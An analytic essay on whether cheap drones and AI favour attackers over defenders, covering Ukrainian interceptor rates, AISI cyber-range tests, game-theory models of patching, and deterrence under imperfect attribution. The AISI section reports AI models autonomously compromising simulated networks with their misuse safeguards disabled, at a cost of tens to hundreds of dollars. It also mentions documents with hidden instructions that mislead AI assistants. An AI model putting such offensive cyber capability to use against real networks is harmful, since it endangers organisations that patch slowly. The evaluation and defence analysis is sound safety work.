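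By February 2026 interceptors accounted for more than 70% of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv, according to Ukrainian military figures reported by Libertad Digital. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week that month, but its attacks then declined noticeably.

Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July. Propeller-driven interceptors are too slow to chase them from behind, so they have to meet them head-on, with a brief chance to hit and little hope of a second try. In September Russia used more than 2,730 jet drones and Ukraine stopped only about 55%, according to UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"*. Ukraine was still stopping more than 90% of the older type.

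Ukraine's interception rate against jet drones then made up much of its earlier decline. The official rate was 66% in October. In the week of 22–28 November, Ukraine destroyed 871 of 1,126 jet drones, or 77%, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. It stopped 91% of the other drones that week, including decoys. The remaining 255 jet drones and roughly 70 others got through, according to Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

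These rates show how quickly a technical advantage can lose its value. If a jet drone costs $105,000 and 45% get through, as in September, Russia pays about $233,000 for each one that does. At the late November rate, it pays about $464,000. If an older drone costs $35,000 and the defence stops 91%, Russia pays about $389,000 for each one that gets through. On these assumptions, jet drones cost more per arrival than older ones once Ukraine destroys more than 73% of the jets.

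The two drones' costs are close enough that the size of the warhead matters. The newest jet, the Geran-5, can carry 90 kilograms of explosive, compared with about 50 for a Shahed. Under the two-thirds rule for blast, that flattens about one and a half times the area, which brings the jet's cost for the same damage back below the older drone's. The price estimates are also rough, and the interception rates come from a government at war. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) gives similar drone totals for all of November, with 5,284 stopped out of 6,421. But it also reports that Ukraine shot down at least 194 missiles while Russia launched at least 159, so its figures need caution.

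Both sides now want to build more. President Zelenskyy said internal Russian documents showed planned spending on jet drones and other loitering munitions for 2027. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) puts that spending at $12 billion. If all of it went on jet drones at $105,000 each, Russia could buy about 114,000. That is about 9,500 a month, roughly three times the 3,000 that Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia makes now. Stopping every one at $24,000 each would cost Ukraine about $2.7 billion.

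A good cost ratio does little for Ukraine until it has the interceptors. It would still need factories to make more than 200,000 fast ones, and crews and radars in the right places. Six Ukrainian companies received about $22 million of state money in 2025 to develop interceptors and components. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said in NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) that engineers could match the jets' speed but would struggle to produce such interceptors cheaply in large numbers.

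### Have drones revolutionised war?

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and four colleagues argued that drones did not by themselves favour the attacker or make weak armies equal to strong ones. They described air warfare as a contest between aircraft trying to avoid detection and defenders trying to find them, which the more skilled side tends to win. In the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, they found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and electronic warfare and needed support from other forces.

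The war in Ukraine supports much of the argument made by Calcara and his colleagues. Interceptors beat propeller drones, jet-powered drones then outran the interceptors, and within a few months the defence began to catch up. Even a successful refinery raid depends on intelligence officers and detailed planning. But Calcara and his colleagues studied wars in which the best-known drones were reusable aircraft costing millions of dollars, and an air force cannot afford to lose nine in ten of those. Russia has accepted losses at that rate among its Shaheds for years, so a defence can shoot down almost all the drones in one raid and still face another 200 the next night.

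Drones engaged 80% to 85% of front-line targets by 2025, according to KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025). This may have helped the defender on the ground, because troops who advance in the open are easy to find and hit. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition concerns the cost of taking territory, so by that measure cheap drones could strengthen defence at the front even as they make it harder to protect a city behind it.

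### Could a swarm match a weapon of mass destruction?

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, a chapter first circulated in 2022, Matthijs Maas and two co-authors asked whether swarms of autonomous weapons could kill on the scale of existing weapons of mass destruction. They concluded that this was unlikely in the near term, because production limits and high costs still left swarms uncompetitive.

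Production has since become much less of a limit. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, and by late 2025 its industry could make ten million a year. At the 75% hit rate reported in Bondar's interviews, 100,000 hits would take about 133,000 drones, or about five days of output at that capacity.

A nuclear weapon is still cheaper than a drone swarm meant to kill as many people. At $575 each, 133,000 drones cost $77 million. The American plan of 2013 put a nuclear weapon at about $20 million, and one exploding over a dense city could kill 100,000 people. The swarm therefore costs about four times as much if every hit kills one person. That is a very generous assumption, since people would take cover and walls stop small drones. Both figures omit delivery costs, and the nuclear figure also omits the plants a country must build before its first bomb.

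Delivery is a far greater obstacle for the swarm. Most FPV drones fly only ten or twenty kilometres, so an attacker would first have to bring them close to the city. Ukraine did something similar on a much smaller scale in June 2025, when it launched drones from near the Russian bombers it attacked. Because people still pilot the drones, 133,000 flights in a day would also need more than 13,000 pilots if each flew ten. A slower attack would need fewer pilots, but it would give people time to shelter and the defender time to find the launch sites. Software that let a few people direct the whole swarm would remove most of that labour, but when Bondar wrote, Ukraine had tested such coordination only in small experiments.

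## Does AI make cyberattack cheaper faster than it makes defence cheaper?

The main cost of a cyberattack is skilled labour, whereas each drone added to a swarm needs more parts, transport and crew time. AI models can now do some of a hacker's work cheaply. In a British government test in 2026, a model took control of part of a simulated company network for $168 of computing, probably less than a tenth of what a specialist would have charged.

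Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find flaws in their own systems. But they must also repair the flaws and install the repairs on every affected machine, which is still slow. Cheaper AI therefore helps organisations that repair quickly, and could leave the many slower ones worse off.

### What the tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks built to be attacked. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

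In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover of the network. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Nobody was defending the network, and the models started with access to it.

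AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. The totals were 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

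AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. A full 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Two Chinese models that anyone can download were cheaper, at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are the costs of unsuccessful attempts, since none of the four models finished the range.

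*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median successful attack on Zero Energy cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, and cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The saving depends on how long a person would take to do the same work. The next table uses an assumed rate of $100 an hour for a specialist. Its first row uses AISI's estimate of 20 hours for The Last Ones, which is probably too low for Zero Energy because that one is harder.

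| Specialist's time | Specialist's cost | Saving with GPT-6 Astra | Saving with GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | $2,000 | 4.7-fold | 12-fold |
| 40 hours | $4,000 | 9-fold | 24-fold |
| 168 hours | $16,800 | 39-fold | 100-fold |

On these assumptions, GPT-6.2 Astra cuts the cost by a factor of 10 to 100, Oppenheimer's range, if the work would take a specialist between about 17 and 168 hours. But Oppenheimer was estimating the whole cost of destroying an area, and the $168 covers only one stage of an attack.

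The cost of that stage may keep falling. AISI also measures the longest task, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The growth in task length doesn't translate exactly into a sixfold annual fall in cost, because newer models may cost more per token and only six of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

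### What the $168 leaves out

An attacker has to pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a measure, proposed by the security company Irregular, that accounts for this by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If Mythos Preview cost the same $85 per attempt as Opus, ten attempts at The Last Ones would cost $850, or $283 per success with three successes and $142 with six. If it cost five times as much, each success would cost $1,417 or $708, both more than a third of the $2,000 cost of a specialist.

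Failures matter less for Zero Energy, because the Astra models solved it in every completed run. The average cost could still be higher than the median if a few runs were very expensive. An attacker on an unfamiliar network also has to decide when to give up, and risks either abandoning an attempt that would have succeeded or spending more on one that will fail. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million.

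Zero Energy was also easier to attack than its designers intended. According to Help Net Security, a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though they had no login credentials. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse and turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it.

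A security team could remove much of the saving. If it stopped nine attempts in ten, the computing cost per success would rise from $168 to $1,680. It might also catch a human specialist, but a careful one may be harder to notice than the model, which AISI did not require to avoid detection.

Real attackers also have to choose a victim, get in, turn their access into money or damage, and avoid arrest. Suppose a criminal operation costs $10,000, of which the stage that AISI tested accounts for $2,000. Cutting that stage to $168 lowers the total by 18%, to $8,168. If another $6,000 goes on skilled labour that AI can do for $500, the total falls to $2,668, about a quarter of the original. Cutting the total tenfold would require the remaining $2,000 to fall as well.

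Other omissions may make the test understate what attackers can do. AISI did not test how much a model could help a human attacker, and better software around the model or a larger budget might improve the results. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the simulated network may also be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. But he said the test did not prove they could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

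### Cheaper search for both sides

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI also spent two weeks using AI to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform. One model found a serious flaw that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding the flaw cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

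The staff cost more than the tokens. If three engineers worked for ten days at £500 a day each, their time would have cost £15,000. Asking a model to review the source code was the easiest method to start, but it took the most human time because experienced engineers had to work out which of its many alarming reports were real. Some reports described deliberate design choices, and others problems that the engineers had already dealt with elsewhere.

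Software companies can also find flaws before customers install a product. Murphy and Stone recount how Google used AI to find a bug that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program, and repaired it before release. A repair at that stage changes only one copy of the program. After release, thousands of organisations may have to interrupt their work to install the repair, after checking that it doesn't break anything.

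A numerical example illustrates Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument that growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a program has ten flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. Each search by either side has a one in ten chance of finding any given flaw, and the searches are independent. The attacker wins by finding a flaw that the defender has not repaired.

The next table shows the attacker's chance of winning as the price of a search falls tenfold, then tenfold again. The last column assumes that a fifth of the flaws the defender finds are still unrepaired when the attack comes.

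| Searches each side can afford | Defender repairs every flaw it finds | One repair in five is late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 62% |
| 10 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 89% |

With ten searches each, both sides find six or seven flaws, and the attacker almost always finds at least one that the defender missed. With 100 searches each, both sides find practically all the flaws, so the attacker's success depends on whether the defender repairs them in time. Even if only one repair in a hundred were late, the attacker would have a nearly 10% chance of finding an unrepaired flaw.

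Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is theoretical, and this example assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use the same AI model, they may tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first. Defenders with early access to the best models have a few months to search first. AISI found that leading downloadable models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects downloadable models as capable as Astra during 2027.

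### How fast repair can make attack unprofitable

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study what it takes for repeated testing and repair to protect a system. They write about attacks on AI systems, such as a document with hidden instructions that mislead an AI assistant, but the mathematics can apply to ordinary software too. They assume that a defender repairs every flaw it finds by the next round of testing, that later updates do not undo the repair, and that every remaining flaw has at least some minimum chance, ε, of discovery in each round. If the system starts with N flaws, the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most:

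N × (1 − ε)^t

With 1,000 flaws and a 10% chance of finding each one per round, the defender needs 94 rounds to get this figure below 5%. If AI raises the chance to 30%, the defender needs only 28. But each round takes at least as long as a repair. If repairs take a month, 28 rounds take more than two years, while a defender with a 10% chance of finding each flaw who makes repairs in a day can finish 94 rounds in about three months.

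Majumdar and Chavan show that when a system keeps growing, its defender can eventually block each attack and still never have all of them blocked at any one time, because new attacks keep becoming possible.

Majumdar and Chavan also ask how much protection is enough to make an attacker give up. They model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws before a break-in and on repairing the damage after one, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. Majumdar and Chavan work out the cheapest combination of spending that deters an attack, and illustrate their results with numerical experiments rather than records of real attacks.

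A simplified version of such a game, with invented numbers, shows why the combination matters. The defender's searches would find a given flaw x times a month on average, and its repair speed is r, so a break-in lasts 1/r months. An attacker who would find the flaw a times a month has a chance of a/(a + x) of finding it first. The attacker gains b for each month inside, so the expected gain is:

a/(a + x) × b/r

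The attacker pays c for each unit of search, a. Since a/(a + x) is always less than a/x, an attack cannot be profitable once x × r is at least b/c, where b is the value to the attacker of a month inside. If b is $16,000 and c is $1,000, the defender needs x × r to be at least 16. Suppose each unit of x costs the defender $1,000 and each unit of r costs $4,000.

| Discovery rate x | Repair speed r | Defender's cost |
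|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | $20,000 |
| 8 | 2 | $16,000 |
| 4 | 4 | $20,000 |
| 1 | 16 | $65,000 |

The defender spends least by splitting its money equally between search and repair. If AI then makes search ten times cheaper for the attacker, x × r has to reach 160. If search also becomes ten times cheaper for the defender, the defender can raise x to 80, leave r at 2 and still pay $16,000. If only the attacker's search becomes cheaper, the defender has to pay at least about $51,000.

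So in this example, a tenfold fall in the cost of searching for both sides does not favour the attacker. But this result depends on the defender being protected as soon as it finds a flaw. If slow installation of fixes keeps x at 1, the defender cannot use its saving. It then has to end break-ins within about four and a half hours instead of two days, and its cost rises from $65,000 to about $640,000.

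### Why more defence can make attack more effective

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, assumes that AI helps an attacker in two ways. It makes attacks stronger against any target, and it makes the defender's own AI less effective, for example by helping the attacker avoid detection. Bono defines a ratio, R, which is how much one more unit of the attacker's AI raises the chance of a break-in, divided by how much one more unit of the defender's AI lowers it. When R is above 1, the attacker's next unit has the larger effect. For a single point of attack:

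R = h′(1 + δds) / (hδs) + |δ′|d / δ

Here d is the amount of AI the defender has deployed, δ is the effectiveness of each unit, and s adjusts δ for the quality of the defender's information. The attacker's AI has strength h, and another unit of it adds h′ to that strength and reduces δ by |δ′|.

R rises when the attacker's next unit adds more strength or does more to weaken the defence, when the defender has poor information, and when the defender deploys more AI. Suppose h is 1.5, h′ is 0.3, δ is 0.5, |δ′| is 0.1 and s is 1. R is then 0.4 with no defensive AI, 1.2 with two units and 2.0 with four. Each extra unit of defence lowers the risk by less than the one before, and increases what the attacker gains by weakening the defence.

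A rising R doesn't mean that the defender should stop spending, because more defensive AI still lowers the chance of a break-in. If that chance was 20% before either side used AI, these figures put it at 27% with no defensive AI, 16% with two units and 11% with four. R compares units of AI rather than dollars. Multiplying R by the price of a unit of defence and dividing by the price of a unit of attack converts it to a comparison in dollars, which does not change if both prices fall by the same factor.

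Bono considers whether defenders could cancel the attacker's advantage by using AI to attack their own systems. He argues that this helps, but that attackers can adapt immediately, while defenders have to keep their systems running and compatible as they change them. Equal access to AI may therefore not bring equal benefits. His formula doesn't show how large the difference is, because he derives his results from assumed relationships and illustrates them with functions he chose. Somebody would have to estimate h and δ from actual break-ins to find out whether R is above or below 1.

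Bono's main result is that adding possible points of attack, such as email accounts, laptops and cloud services, gives the attacker an advantage when information from one point does not help protect the others. The defender's effort is then spread thinner and can become almost useless at each point. The advantage disappears if a warning at any point improves detection everywhere.

### Organisations that update late

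All of these models assume that the defender makes an effort. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organisations" for companies that make little effort, rely on old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. These figures suggest that most businesses do not make security a priority, although a company without an update policy may still update quickly.

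Many of these companies used to be protected because attacking them was unprofitable. Suppose a criminal has a 30% chance of breaking into a small company and would earn $5,000 by succeeding. The expected return is $1,500, which is less than the $2,000 cost of a specialist's time but far more than $168 of computing. If the other costs are also low, the attack becomes profitable.

Faster attacks also leave less time to install patches. Once a software company publishes a patch, attackers know that every copy without it has a flaw. Murphy and Stone cite an average of three weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, so a company that updated within two weeks would usually finish first. But the NCSC, in a warning quoted by Assured (2025), said that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. If attackers need three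 days, a company that takes 14 days to update is exposed for 11. Halving its installation time to seven days would still leave it exposed for four.

The average break-in rate can fall while many organisations become less safe. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 320 update quickly. These are mostly large firms that skilled attackers already target, and 20% of them suffer a break-in each year. AI-assisted defence cuts this to 4%. Among the 680 slower companies, the rate rises from 5% to 10% as attacks get cheaper. Total break-ins fall from 98 a year to about 81, but the number at slower companies doubles from 34 to 68.

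These rates are invented, but the NCSC considers a similar split almost certain, between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable.

Slower companies may not catch up without outside pressure. Murphy and Stone report that firms tend to increase security spending sharply after a successful attack rather than before one. They also note that a company rarely pays for all the harm to customers whose data it loses. A security budget that makes sense for the company can therefore be too small for everyone else.

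### Where a defensive budget should go

Most defenders should spend more on repair before they pay for more searching. In the earlier example, with ten flaws and 100 searches on each side, the attacker had an 89% chance of success when one repair in five was late. Doubling the defender's searches would barely lower that chance, because the defender already finds every flaw. Cutting late repairs to one in twenty would lower the attacker's chance to 40%.

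Haigh advises organisations to repair vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. This is hard, because a rushed repair can stop a factory or a hospital system. Organisations may have to spend money on test systems, spare machines and people who can approve changes at night. If an organisation already has a long list of unrepaired flaws, these help it more than an AI that finds new ones.

Removing systems from the internet helps even if repairs stay slow. If each exposed flaw has an independent one-in-five chance of being repaired late, an attacker facing ten flaws has an 89% chance of finding at least one still open. That chance falls to 67% with five flaws and 36% with two. NCSC New Zealand recommends starting with a list of systems that are reachable from the internet. An organisation should disconnect or replace old systems that it can't repair or monitor, because finding flaws more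 cheaply doesn't protect those systems.

Some attackers will still get in, so organisations also need to detect and end break-ins. They should test the monitoring they buy. During AISI's search of its own platform, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the AI agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it as abnormal. Separate networks and tested backups can limit the damage (D in the formula for k) when detection fails. If a company can restore its files in a day, it has less reason to pay a criminal who locks them.

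Small companies can't do all of this themselves, and it would be wasteful for each of them to try. A software supplier that repairs a flaw and installs the update automatically can protect every customer at once. If this costs $1 million and reaches 10,000 companies, that is $100 per company, probably less than each would pay for an hour or two of a specialist's time. Governments could support such work directly or require it from suppliers.

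Sharing warnings has a similar advantage. Bono argues that companies may spend too much on private defences that only divert attackers to other targets, and too little on shared information that would help everyone. He offers this as a conjecture that extends his model. It is most plausible when an attacker uses the same method against many companies, because the first victim's warning can then protect the rest. But the warning only helps companies that have someone to read it and can act before the attacker reaches them.

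## Does the threat of retaliation still deter when attack is cheap?

A defender that cannot stop every attack can still discourage some by threatening to retaliate. Cheaper attacks weaken this threat mainly when the attacker expects to stay anonymous or to provoke only a mild response.

### Which attacks become worthwhile

Suppose an attack would bring the attacker a gain of b and cost it c. The victim has a chance q of identifying and punishing the attacker, and the punishment would cost the attacker r. The attack is worthwhile if:

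b > c + q × r

Here c is the cost of a whole attack, unlike k, which is the cost per unit of damage. The gain b already allows for the chance that the attack fails, so a stronger defence deters by lowering b.

If the cost falls from c to c′, an attack becomes worthwhile only if b lies between c′ + q × r and c + q × r. In the next table, the attacker would gain 100 from an attack and lose 1,000 if punished, and the cost of attacking falls a hundredfold, from 60 to 0.6.

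| Chance of punishment q | Expected punishment q × r | Gain needed at a cost of 60 | Gain needed at a cost of 0.6 | Would a gain of 100 be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900 | 960 | 900.6 | No, at either cost |
| 0.05 | 50 | 110 | 50.6 | Only at the lower cost |

The attacker saves 59.4 either way. With a 90% chance of punishment, the expected punishment is 900, so the saving makes little difference and even a free attack would not be worthwhile. With a 5% chance, the expected punishment is only 50, and before the saving, the attack's own cost made up more than half of the deterrent.

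The smallest chance of punishment that still deters is (b − c)/r, where b is the attacker's gain, c is the cost of the attack and r is the punishment. With a punishment of 1,000, this minimum rises from 4% to about 10% when the cost falls, and a competent investigator might still achieve 10%. If the victim would impose only minor sanctions, costing the attacker 100, the minimum rises from 40% to over 99%. A punishment of 50 cannot deter the cheaper attack, even if the victim identifies the attacker every time.

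Low cost therefore matters most for attacks that are hard to trace or too small to provoke serious punishment. The theft of a company's files may be both. Low cost matters less for a missile strike on a nuclear power's capital, which is easy to trace and large enough to provoke serious punishment. The formula also assumes that the attacker cares about punishment, and some terrorist groups may not.

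### Many small attacks

A lower cost also lets an attacker replace one large attack with many small ones. Suppose the attacker divides a gain of 100 among 100 attacks, and the victim considers each too minor to punish. The attacker would lose heavily if each attack cost 60, but at 0.6 each it spends 60 in total and finishes 40 ahead.

Repeated attacks give the victim more chances to identify the attacker. If the chance is 5% for each attack, the victim has a 64% chance of identifying the attacker at least once in 20 attacks. But an attacker that gains 100 each time and stops when caught will make 20 attacks on average. At the lower cost, its total net gain before punishment is nearly 2,000, so a single punishment of 1,000 would not deter it. The victim would have to threaten to punish it for the whole series.

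Governments sometimes choose not to retaliate with force for an expensive loss when nobody dies. An interview in Gulan (2026), a Kurdish magazine, gives two examples: Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone in 2019, and the United States lost an MQ-9 over the Black Sea in 2023. Neither loss led to a direct military response. President Trump said he called off an airstrike on Iran in 2019 because killing perhaps 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Both incidents were attacks on drones rather than by them, but they suggest that the punishment for an attack depends partly on whether it kills anyone.

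### New attackers make old ones safer

Cheaper attacks also bring in new attackers, which makes it harder to know whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem with one defender and several possible attackers. The defender's evidence may be missing, false or misleading. The defender gains y by retaliating but loses 1 if the suspect is innocent, so it retaliates only when it believes the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, it must be more than 75% sure.

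How sure it can be depends on the other suspects as well as the evidence. If false alarms are negligible, the chance that suspect A is guilty is:

a × e for suspect A, divided by the sum of a × e for all suspects

The probability that a suspect is guilty depends on how often each suspect attacks and how often its attacks leave the kind of evidence found. Suppose investigators find software tools that appear in 60% of country A's attacks and in 10% of the attacks by each group that imitates it. If A and each imitator attack equally often, then with one imitator the probability that A is guilty is 86%, and the defender retaliates. With three imitators the probability falls to 67%. With ten it falls to 38%, and A no longer has to fear retaliation, although its own methods haven't changed.

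Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before, because each of them comes under less suspicion. Their model fixes the number of possible attackers, but it can represent a group that cannot yet afford to attack as an attacker that never uses its opportunities. A fall in the cost of attack then has the same effect as making that group more aggressive.

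Cheaper attacks make a defender less confident that the main suspect is responsible when attacks by others grow faster than attacks by that suspect. If every existing attacker instead attacks twice as often, their shares of the attacks stay the same, and the defender has slightly more reason to suspect each of them after an alarm, because the alarm is less likely to be false.

Attackers already try to shift blame onto countries known for similar attacks. American officials concluded that Russian military intelligence was behind a cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, and that it had used North Korean internet addresses to make the attack look North Korean. North Korea was an obvious suspect because it had earlier attacked Sony Pictures.

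A government that misidentifies an attacker can also come close to punishing the wrong country. In 1998 the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq when intruders took data from American military computers. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. According to Baliga and colleagues, the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

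AI may make such mistakes more common. Investigators sometimes recognise an attacker by the language and style of its code, but these clues become less useful if attackers in different countries write their code with the same AI model. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) add that AI could lead to more weapons that are hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and germs that take a long time to cause illness, or could produce disinformation that hides who was responsible.

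Generous and his co-authors, who work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, contrast this with a nuclear attack on the United States, which satellites and forensic analysis would almost certainly trace. They offer scenarios rather than measurements. AI might also help investigators find patterns that people miss.

### When better attribution backfires

Getting better at identifying attackers usually strengthens deterrence, but Baliga and colleagues found exceptions. In one invented example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but any sign of a Saudi attack is conclusive. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

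Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but a third of them look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure who launched an attack that looks Saudi, so it stops retaliating for those, and Saudi Arabia attacks more often. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran also becomes less sure who launched the attacks that look Israeli. In the end Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can.

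In another example, with only one attacker, the United States sometimes retaliates when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, though the alarm might be false. Investigators then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which they can find in a quarter of North Korean attacks. When they don't find it, the alarm looks more likely to be false, so the United States retaliates less often. In this example, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 25% to 33%.

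These examples suggest that a government should be wary of sensors that detect more attacks without showing who carried them out, though they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. In the model, reducing false alarms always helps, as does detecting more attacks that investigators can reliably trace.

*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends harsh retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not. In the early 2000s, hackers stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from US military networks in a series of intrusions known as Titan Rain. The United States did not retaliate, which Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes to uncertainty about who was responsible.

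According to the interview in Gulan, states generally want strong evidence before they assign blame for a drone incident. They do not always wait for it after more serious attacks. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and bombed targets there two weeks later. A group that wants to start a war between two rivals could exploit such a response.

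### Is a cheap threat more believable?

Retaliation can get cheaper too, but deterrence theorists have long argued that a threat is most convincing when the country making it has to spend or risk a lot. The United States stationed thousands of troops in Germany during the Cold War partly because their deaths in a Soviet invasion would make it hard for the United States to stay out of the war.

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014) that a costly commitment shows that a country is willing to start fighting, but not that it will continue. Keeping one American service member in Afghanistan cost $2.1 million a year, and the public could turn against a war that killed many of them. An MQ-9 Reaper drone cost about $12 million, a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter, and put no pilot at risk. An enemy might therefore find it easier to believe that drone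 strikes would go on for years.

The effect of drones on deterrence depends on which response they replace. Suppose a ground war would do 1,000 units of damage to an aggressor, but the aggressor sees only a 10% chance that the victim would start one. The expected punishment is 100. Switching to a drone campaign that would do 300 units of damage and has a 60% chance of happening raises the expected punishment to 180. If the chance of a ground war had been 50%, the same switch would cut the expected punishment from 500 to 180. Baliga and colleagues similarly find that a more destructive means of retaliation always helps the defender, while a milder one can weaken deterrence.

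Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign military officers who were studying at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. According to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, her results challenged the belief that costly threats are the most credible. But officers' survey answers may be a poor guide to what a government would do under attack.

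Zegart limited her claim to confrontations in which only one side has advanced drones. That condition is now harder to meet because cheap precision weapons are within reach of "states and nonstate actors", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*. When both sides can retaliate cheaply, each may believe the other's threats and still expect to endure the punishment. Ukraine has repeatedly struck Russian oil refineries with long-range drones, but Russia still launches thousands of drones at Ukraine every month.

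Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto object that drones make it hard to promise restraint. A militant who expects a strike whatever he does has no reason to change his behaviour. In an abstract quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), Grieco and Hutto conclude that armed drones inflict heavy harm but are poor tools for coercing terrorists.

The deterrence condition should therefore count only the extra punishment that an attack brings. If q₀ is the chance of suffering the same punishment without attacking, the attack is worthwhile when:

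b > c + (q − q₀) × r

Punishment deters nothing if q₀ equals q, however severe it is.

### Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russia's strategic bombers with small drones it had smuggled into the country. Its agents hid the drones in wooden cabins on lorries near several air bases and opened the roofs by remote control. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. President Zelenskyy said the operation used 117 drones and took about 18 months to prepare. According to Ukraine's security service, pilots controlled the drones remotely, and AI took control of some that lost their signal.

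Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and done $7 billion of damage. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Russia denied that any were beyond repair. Ten aircraft would be worth about $1.7 billion at Ukraine's implied average of about $170 million each.

Ukraine has not published the full cost. At an assumed $2,000 each, the drones would have cost $234,000. Even if agents, lorries and 18 months of planning raised the total to $20 million, Ukraine would have spent just over a cent per dollar of damage.

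The attack would have been worthwhile at ten times that price. Cheap drones mattered because Ukraine had no missile that could reach Siberia, and drones small enough to smuggle close to their targets did not need a long range. AI contributed much less than the smuggling, since people flew the drones and AI was a backup.

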